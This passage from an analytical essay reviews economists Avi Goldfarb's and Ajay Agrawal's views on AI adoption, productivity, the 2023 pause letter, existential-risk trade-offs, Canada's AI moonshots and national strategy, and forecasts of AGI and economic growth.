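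The third problem is liability. A hospital may prefer a summary to a full transcript because a single badly chosen word could count against it in court. Financial advisers have the same problem because the rules on recording client calls implicitly treat notes as summaries. Some older evidence suggests that such fears matter. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Electronic Discovery and the Adoption of Information Technology*, found that hospitals were a third less likely to adopt electronic records in states whose rules made it easier to use those records in court.

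Goldfarb's ranking of the obstacles is his own judgment, and he gave no measurement of either. The scribe is also a favourable example for him because the software already works fairly well, and it is only a point solution. A system solution in medicine would be more like nurses diagnosing with a machine's help, which would require changing the rules on who may diagnose as well as the rules on data.

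### How far adoption has gone

Individuals have taken up AI quickly. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026), a review for a think tank sceptical of regulation, reports that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using AI tools by late 2024. Personal computers and the internet spread more slowly at the same stage. A separate survey found that 35.9% of American workers had used generative AI by December 2025.

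Adoption by firms varies much more between countries. Wang (2026), in *Canada Can't Subsidize Its Way to AI Adoption*, reports that 42% of firms in Denmark, 37.8% in Finland and 26% in Germany used AI in 2025. In Canada the figure is only about 12%, and the government wants to raise it to 60% by 2034. National surveys may not cover the same kinds of firm, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Canadian firms lag even though, as Wyonch notes, Canadians are among the world's most frequent users of generative AI.

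Regulation doesn't seem to be the main reason Canadian businesses don't adopt AI. More than three-quarters of those with no plans to adopt it say it isn't relevant to what they do. Wang thinks most of them can't see what it could do for them, and doubts that subsidies will help. Britain once offered small firms half the price of approved software, but spent barely 7% of the scheme's budget. Singapore combined a similar subsidy with free advice and a guide for each industry, and the share of its smaller firms using AI rose from 4.2% to 14.5% in a year. Some Canadian firms may be right that AI has little to offer them, but an owner who looks only for a point solution, a machine to do one existing step, could easily overlook a better way to run the whole business.

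People using AI often get much more done in experiments and workplace studies. In one workplace study that Fruits and Stout describe, customer-support workers at a large company resolved 15% more problems an hour with AI. But Wyonch finds no link so far between the spread of AI and faster productivity growth across the G7 countries, although the studies behind that finding date from 2024.

AI has contributed to American growth mainly through investment. Spending in AI-related categories, such as computers, software and data centres, accounted for 37% of real growth in the first nine months of 2025. That spending counts towards GDP whether or not anyone uses the equipment well.

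Many economists explain the missing productivity gains with the productivity J-curve. Firms first put time and money into training and new ways of working, which official statistics mostly don't count as investment. Measured productivity can therefore stall or fall before it rises. Fruits and Stout point out that flat figures fit both this explanation and the view that AI's gains will stay modest.

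Goldfarb distinguishes between trying a tool and making "meaningful use" of it. In June 2025 he said that hundreds of millions of people were using AI but that it was probably not yet having a meaningful impact on business, though this was changing from month to month. Adoption figures don't separate the two kinds of use, because a firm may count as a user when a few employees draft emails with a chatbot. Most Canadian firms that have adopted AI report little change in employment, which fits his view but is only indirect evidence about how they organize work.

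Some effects of AI may arrive before firms reorganize around it. One study in Fruits and Stout's review estimates that after ChatGPT's release, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 16% relative to its trend, while senior employment held steady. If AI caused that fall, firms were able to hire fewer beginners without first redesigning their whole operation.

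### Where the comparison with electricity may fail

Electricity may be a poor guide to how long AI's larger gains will take. Factories had to install motors and rearrange heavy machinery, but people need little money or skill to start using generative AI, as Wyonch emphasizes. Unlike electric motors, AI can also help with the redesign, for instance by writing the software that a new workflow requires.

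Agrawal and colleagues wrote in 2018 that past general purpose technologies are unlikely to be a useful guide if artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do almost all the work that humans can do, is imminent. A firm could give such a machine a whole job without first working out how to divide the tasks between machine and worker, which would remove one cause of delay. But a hospital would still need to know whether the machine is allowed to see patients' records and who is liable when it makes a mistake.

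## Public advice and forecasts on regulation, Canada and AGI

### Goldfarb on the 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter in which it asked AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories posed four questions, about losing control of civilization, building machines that replace humans, spreading propaganda and automating jobs. They clearly expected the answer to each to be no. Goldfarb responded in a *Canadian Journal of Economics* article, *Pause artificial intelligence research* (2024). In his 2025 talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, he went through the four questions and usually answered "maybe" or "it depends".

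The exception was loss of control, which Goldfarb called a blank slate. He said economists have no good models of what it means to control a civilization, and the existing rigorous work doesn't point much either way. This is a fair account of economics, but it doesn't show that the risk is small, because what economists have studied isn't evidence of how a very capable machine would behave. Goldfarb doesn't claim otherwise, but some of his other answers assume that people stay in charge.

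He said the answer on machines that might outsmart and replace us depends on what they do. Machines that can innovate would let people produce more with less, which would probably be fantastic for many humans. In *Pause Artificial Intelligence Research*, a set of slides on the letter, Goldfarb also quotes a proposal for a darker case, in which nobody can halt progress and the scarce things people need become too expensive for them. The proposal is to ban the sale of such things where people already own them, so that they can keep using them. But the ban would work only if humans still had enough control to enforce it.

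Goldfarb then described a model by the economist Charles Jones of how much existential risk, here meaning the risk of human extinction, we should accept in return for the benefits of AI. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. A stripped-down calculation shows why. Suppose a person lives for $L_0$ years, consumes $c_0$ a year and gets utility $u(c_0)$ from each year. AI will either kill everyone, with probability $p$, or raise consumption to $c_1$ and lifespan to $L_1$. If being dead counts as zero, the gamble is worth taking when

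$$p < 1 - \frac{L_0\,u(c_0)}{L_1\,u(c_1)}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that consumption is 1 today and AI multiplies it by ten. If $u(c) = 6 + \ln c$, which rises slowly but without limit, the person should accept a risk of up to 28%. If $u(c) = 7 - 1/c$, which can never exceed 7, the limit is 13%, and even unlimited wealth would raise it only to about 14%. Both formulas give a utility of 6 today. If AI also doubles the person's lifespan, the limit in the second case rises from 13% to 57%, because extra years of life don't lose their value as extra consumption does. Goldfarb drew the same lesson from Jones, that we should accept much more risk if AI greatly improves health.

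Those limits are surprisingly high, and Goldfarb said Jones acknowledges taking standard models of welfare too seriously. The calculation above also ignores everyone who would have been born later. More importantly, it gives the level of risk to accept, not the actual level. Using it requires an estimate of $p$, which depends on the question Goldfarb left unanswered.

He sees nothing good in AI propaganda but expects it to do less damage than the signatories fear. He predicts that people will stop believing videos once anyone can fake one. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and everyone ignores them. Blackmail would become harder because nobody would believe the pictures. Banks would have to stop confirming customers' identities by voice and pay for better checks, which would be a nuisance but wouldn't bring down the financial system.

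This is reassuring about fakes, but people who have learned to ignore videos will ignore real ones too. Goldfarb worries more about motivated reasoning, the habit of believing what we want to be true. He cited work by Daron Acemoglu and James Siderius on how AI could increase polarization in this way. Better verification tools may not help much if people don't want to check.

In his slides, Goldfarb answers the question about jobs with "Wrong question!" In the standard model, people work in order to consume and would rather have the time off. Everyone in the film *The Matrix* has a job for life, as a battery for machines, and nobody would call that a good outcome. Following the economist Betsey Stevenson, Goldfarb separated the question of whether people could find fulfilling ways to spend their time without jobs from the question of whether income would be stable and fairly shared. He thinks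 economists can help with income, but on fulfilment he offered only a personal hope that people would find meaning elsewhere. But the signatories had asked about automating all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", so a model that treats work mainly as a means to consume leaves out part of what worried them.

### Goldfarb on AI's values and the safety net

After the talk, moderator Huiyu Li asked whether regulators should oversee the values that companies build into AI. Goldfarb saw no reason for government to choose those values as long as competition between AI suppliers stays robust. He said a business might want a model that puts honesty first, while someone choosing a personal assistant might want one that makes them feel good. He did not see how anyone could pick one set of values for everybody.

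Competition gives customers what they want, but a model's values also affect other people. A fraudster, for example, would switch to a supplier with fewer scruples. Economists call harm to third parties an externality and often treat it as a reason to regulate, even in a competitive market. Goldfarb's condition also may not hold. In 2026 he told Justified Posteriors that, at the limit, a small number of model builders have extraordinary power because AI spreads their judgment so widely.

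Goldfarb was also cautious about new programmes for displaced workers. If AI suddenly learned to do audits or much of computer programming, thousands of people would be looking for work at once. He said it was not obvious that this called for new policy tools, but that existing income support, health care and education had to be robust enough to cope. He didn't say whether they are, remarking that people's views on that depend on their politics. This gives a government little to act on, because a system that copes with a normal year's layoffs might fail if a whole profession lost its jobs in the same year.

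### Agrawal's moonshots for Canada

In a May 2025 talk reported by Techcouver (2025), Agrawal warned that Canada was relying on its past scientific achievements while other countries moved faster. That September, the federal government appointed him to its AI Strategy Task Force, where he joined the group on scaling up companies and attracting investment (Government of Canada, *AI Strategy Task Force*).

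His submission is a case for "moonshots", a few national goals so ambitious that nobody could reach them without AI. MPAC's *2026 AI Roundtable* (2026), the notes of a meeting held by Ontario's property-assessment agency, summarizes it in detail. Agrawal argued that becoming the best AI country in the world is a meaningless aim unless someone specifies what it would achieve. He proposed five measurable targets instead:

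| Area | Measure | Now | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | Median time from referral to treatment | 120 days | 12 days |
| Education | Grade 3 pupils who are not proficient readers | About 30% | 3% |
| Natural resources | Median time to contain a wildfire or oil spill after detection | 10 hours | 1 hour |
| Defence | Time to detect and classify an incursion by air or sea | 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
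| Homelessness | Median time from first contact to stable housing | 300 days | 30 days |

All five are cuts of 90%. Such different problems are unlikely to all have the same room for improvement, so the figure looks more like a way to force people to redesign the system than an estimate of what AI can do. Agrawal more or less says this. Adding a tool to a hospital's existing process can shorten waits a little, but not by 90%.

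The details of the targets also matter, because a median wait of 12 days could be achieved while almost half of patients still waited for months. The homelessness target is better protected against short-lived results, because it counts only people who stay housed for 180 days.

He gives two reasons for government to lead. The first is that these goals require hospitals, schools, provinces and federal agencies to change together. His example is Estonia, which barred agencies from asking people for data the state already held. The agencies had to build shared systems, and staff could spend their time on unusual cases instead of routine checks. The second reason is that the returns are social. Shorter waits help everyone a little but don't earn any one company much, so venture capitalists won't fund them. Agrawal explains this reason more fully in *Canada Needs an AI 'Moonshot'*, a 2026 magazine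 column.

Both are standard arguments for public action because markets will do too little, but neither shows that a government can do the job. Some participants at the MPAC meeting doubted that it could, given its bureaucracy. Provinces run most of Canada's health care, so Ottawa would have to persuade them to reorganize it. Agrawal would give the work large budgets, invite companies, public bodies and non-profits to bid for it, and choose among them only on their chances of success. He also pointed out that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both smaller economies, committed about 50 times as much to AI as Canada in 2024. But by his own test, spending is the wrong thing to measure. As the co-founder of an AI investment firm, he could also gain from bigger public budgets.

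Agrawal uses "AI sovereignty" to mean keeping Canada's options open, and he doesn't want the country to build everything itself. He wants essential services to be able to keep running if a foreign supplier fails, and he wants Canada to make at least one component that other countries can't do without, which would give it bargaining power. In the column, he adds that public leadership is needed so that Canadian values are part of the systems people depend on. This differs from Goldfarb's view that competition can take care of an AI's values, although Goldfarb was talking about AI in general and Agrawal about essential public services.

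### Whether shorter waits would create jobs

In the same column, Agrawal argues that ambitious goals would also protect jobs. If hospitals use AI to cut waits by 90%, he expects them to need more skilled people to design, manage and improve the new system, whereas using it to maintain today's waits with fewer staff will put people out of work.

This doesn't follow from the target alone. The number of people in a queue equals the number who join each day multiplied by the average wait in days. Suppose 100 patients a day join a queue with an average wait of 120 days, so 12,000 people are waiting. To cut the wait to 12 days, the hospital has to shrink the queue to 1,200 by treating 10,800 extra patients. After that it can go back to treating 100 a day.

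If AI let the same staff treat 125 patients a day, they would clear the backlog in 432 days. The hospital would then need only 80% of its staff, unless shorter waits brought in more patients. Some surely would come, including people who now give up or go abroad, but daily arrivals would have to rise by a quarter to keep everyone busy. Agrawal may be right that running a better system takes more skilled people, but only if the system does more, because faster treatment alone would keep the current staff busy only until the backlog cleared.

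### Owen's safety report and Canada's 2026 strategy

Taylor Owen, who directs the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, advised the same task force on safe AI and public trust. In *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*, Owen starts from harms such as chatbots that fail users in a mental-health crisis, and blames corporate incentives that face little democratic oversight. Owen would extend proposed laws on online harms and consumer privacy to cover AI. According to BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force*, this would include a Digital Safety Commission to investigate complaints, and human review of automated decisions with serious consequences.

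Agrawal and Owen were answering different questions, so Agrawal's emphasis on results doesn't mean he rejects safety rules. But their proposals could conflict. Agrawal wants systems redesigned so that everyone can act on a model's prediction immediately. If the prediction decides who gets surgery or housing first, Owen would want a person to review it, which could use up some of the time saved. But Owen also reports that only 46% of Canadians trust AI systems and 1% trust AI to operate independently, so a moonshot without safeguards might not last long enough to meet its target.

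The government took something from both sides. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the government launched on 4 June 2026, promises an AI Missions Program with "clear, measurable targets", starting with $200 million for health. The program is close to Agrawal's idea, but the strategy sets no numerical target for any of the health mission's aims, which include better access to primary care, shorter emergency-room waits, fewer avoidable visits and less paperwork for doctors. When The Peak asked Agrawal, in *Ajay Agrawal on why AI needs moonshots to work*, how to get the government to accept a moonshot, he said "the proof will be in the pudding".

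The strategy's most prominent target is for 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034. Agrawal argues in his column that Canada should not judge its strategy by how widely it deploys AI. The Canadian Science Policy Centre's *We Should Not Care So Much About AI Adoption Rates* gives a practical reason: once there is a national target, firms report deployments, vendors sell licences that satisfy the target on paper, and nobody has much incentive to admit that a pilot failed.

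The strategy includes a better measure, unexpected deaths on a ward at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. These fell by 26% after the hospital turned on CHARTWatch, software that warns staff hours before a patient is likely to deteriorate. The example supports Agrawal's case for measuring results, but it also counts a little against his dismissal of isolated tools, since CHARTWatch is one tool in one hospital.

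Owen's side got promises of new privacy and online safety laws and $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. But Unpublished's *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026) objects that most of the rules for AI itself are voluntary and that the government did not commit to regulating any type of high-risk system by statute.

### Forecasts of AGI and growth

In their paper on AI policy, Agrawal and colleagues reported three AI specialists' forecasts for AGI from a Toronto conference in October 2017, but gave no date of their own. Ben Goertzel expected it in seven years, by 2024, Richard Sutton's median guess was 2040, and Gary Marcus gave a range of 30 to 70 years. The three economists called AGI "still-speculative", so they based their advice on machine learning and the history of earlier technologies.

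Goldfarb said in June 2025 that he had no strong view on how close AGI was. He was quite confident that AI would transform many parts of the economy within 30 years. He expected this to happen within two years only in some places, and probably not in those with the most to gain.

He was more definite on Justified Posteriors in 2026, when the hosts asked him about three scenarios from a survey of economists. Each describes what AI can do by the end of 2030:

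- **Slow:** AI assists at the level of a PhD student and completes half of coding tasks that take eight hours. Robots can find their way around a home with some help.
- **Moderate:** Laboratories are partly autonomous, AI handles five-day coding tasks and writes high-quality novels, and robots do basic physical tasks.
- **Rapid:** AI outperforms the best humans in research, coding and leadership, and robots can do nearly all physical tasks.

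Goldfarb thought AI had already reached the slow scenario and split the odds about evenly between moderate and rapid, though he later said he should have left 5 to 10% for slow. He was sceptical about the robots but thought five-day coding tasks very likely. The surveyed economists had given 39% to slow, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid, so he considered rapid progress roughly three times as likely as they did.

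Yet Goldfarb expected GDP to grow by only 2 to 3% a year by 2050, close to the economists' forecast of 2.5%. When Andrey Fradkin, one of the hosts, asked what would change if rapid progress were certain, Goldfarb did not give a higher number and said the economy had many bottlenecks. Asked to name the biggest, he said "we'll find out". He also rejected the idea that AI would account for only the half-point rise from today's 2%, because without new inventions growth might have fallen to zero.

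Bottlenecks can hold growth down a long way, but the arithmetic is less favourable to him than it sounds. Suppose every product takes a fixed amount of human work, and AI takes over a share $s$ of that work at no cost. People can then spend all their time on the rest, so output rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-s}.$$

If AI takes over half the work, output doubles, even if nobody gets any better at the other half. Spread over the 24 years to 2050, that is 2.9% a year from AI alone. If it takes over 90%, output rises tenfold, or about 10% a year. So to keep average growth below 3% in the rapid scenario, something else has to get in the way, such as shortages of energy and materials, regulation or slow adoption. Goldfarb has argued elsewhere that rules and habits slow adoption in health care, but he put no numbers on any of this. (The hosts' question was loosely worded. If he meant the growth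 rate around 2050 and not the average until then, an earlier boom would also fit his answer.)

His other argument is that GDP may miss much of the benefit. If robot doctors made medicine very cheap, it might shrink as a share of GDP, as food did when farming became more productive. When Fradkin raised the example of a cure for cancer, Goldfarb replied that it would bring a huge gain in consumer surplus, the difference between what people would be willing to pay for something and what they actually pay. He doubted that GDP statistics had ever properly captured the benefits of antibiotics or flush toilets. A forecast of 2 to 3% is therefore compatible with a much better life in 2050, but this makes it harder to test as a forecast of what AI will do for people.

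Goldfarb admits that the forecasts in *Prediction Machines* were too early for driving and radiology and too late for language and coding, so shifting them all by the same number of years would not have fixed them. These mistakes also affected the career advice he gave in 2017 and 2018, when he told people that writing and coding seemed "inherently human". He now advises young people to get good at learning new skills, since he doesn't know which ones they will need.

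Agrawal has been less specific about timing. He takes the question of AGI seriously enough to have co-edited the 2026 volume on transformative AI, but he gives no date for it in either his column or his interview with The Peak. In the interview he described generative AI as a "genius supply shock". If a donor lent a newsroom 12 Nobel laureates for a year, he said, nobody there would know what to do with them for the first few months. People now use AI to write emails and choose recipes for the same reason. He expects almost every part of the economy to be restructured, with some resistance from workers at first, and thinks good examples of new uses will take a few years to appear.

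When the interviewer also asked what he would say to young people who are pessimistic about AI, Agrawal talked about the opportunities open to them and compared AI to a railway opening up a limitless frontier. He did not discuss whether people might lose control of AI, and the column doesn't either. He also doesn't propose rules for the companies that develop AI, beyond a general call for public leadership on standards and data.
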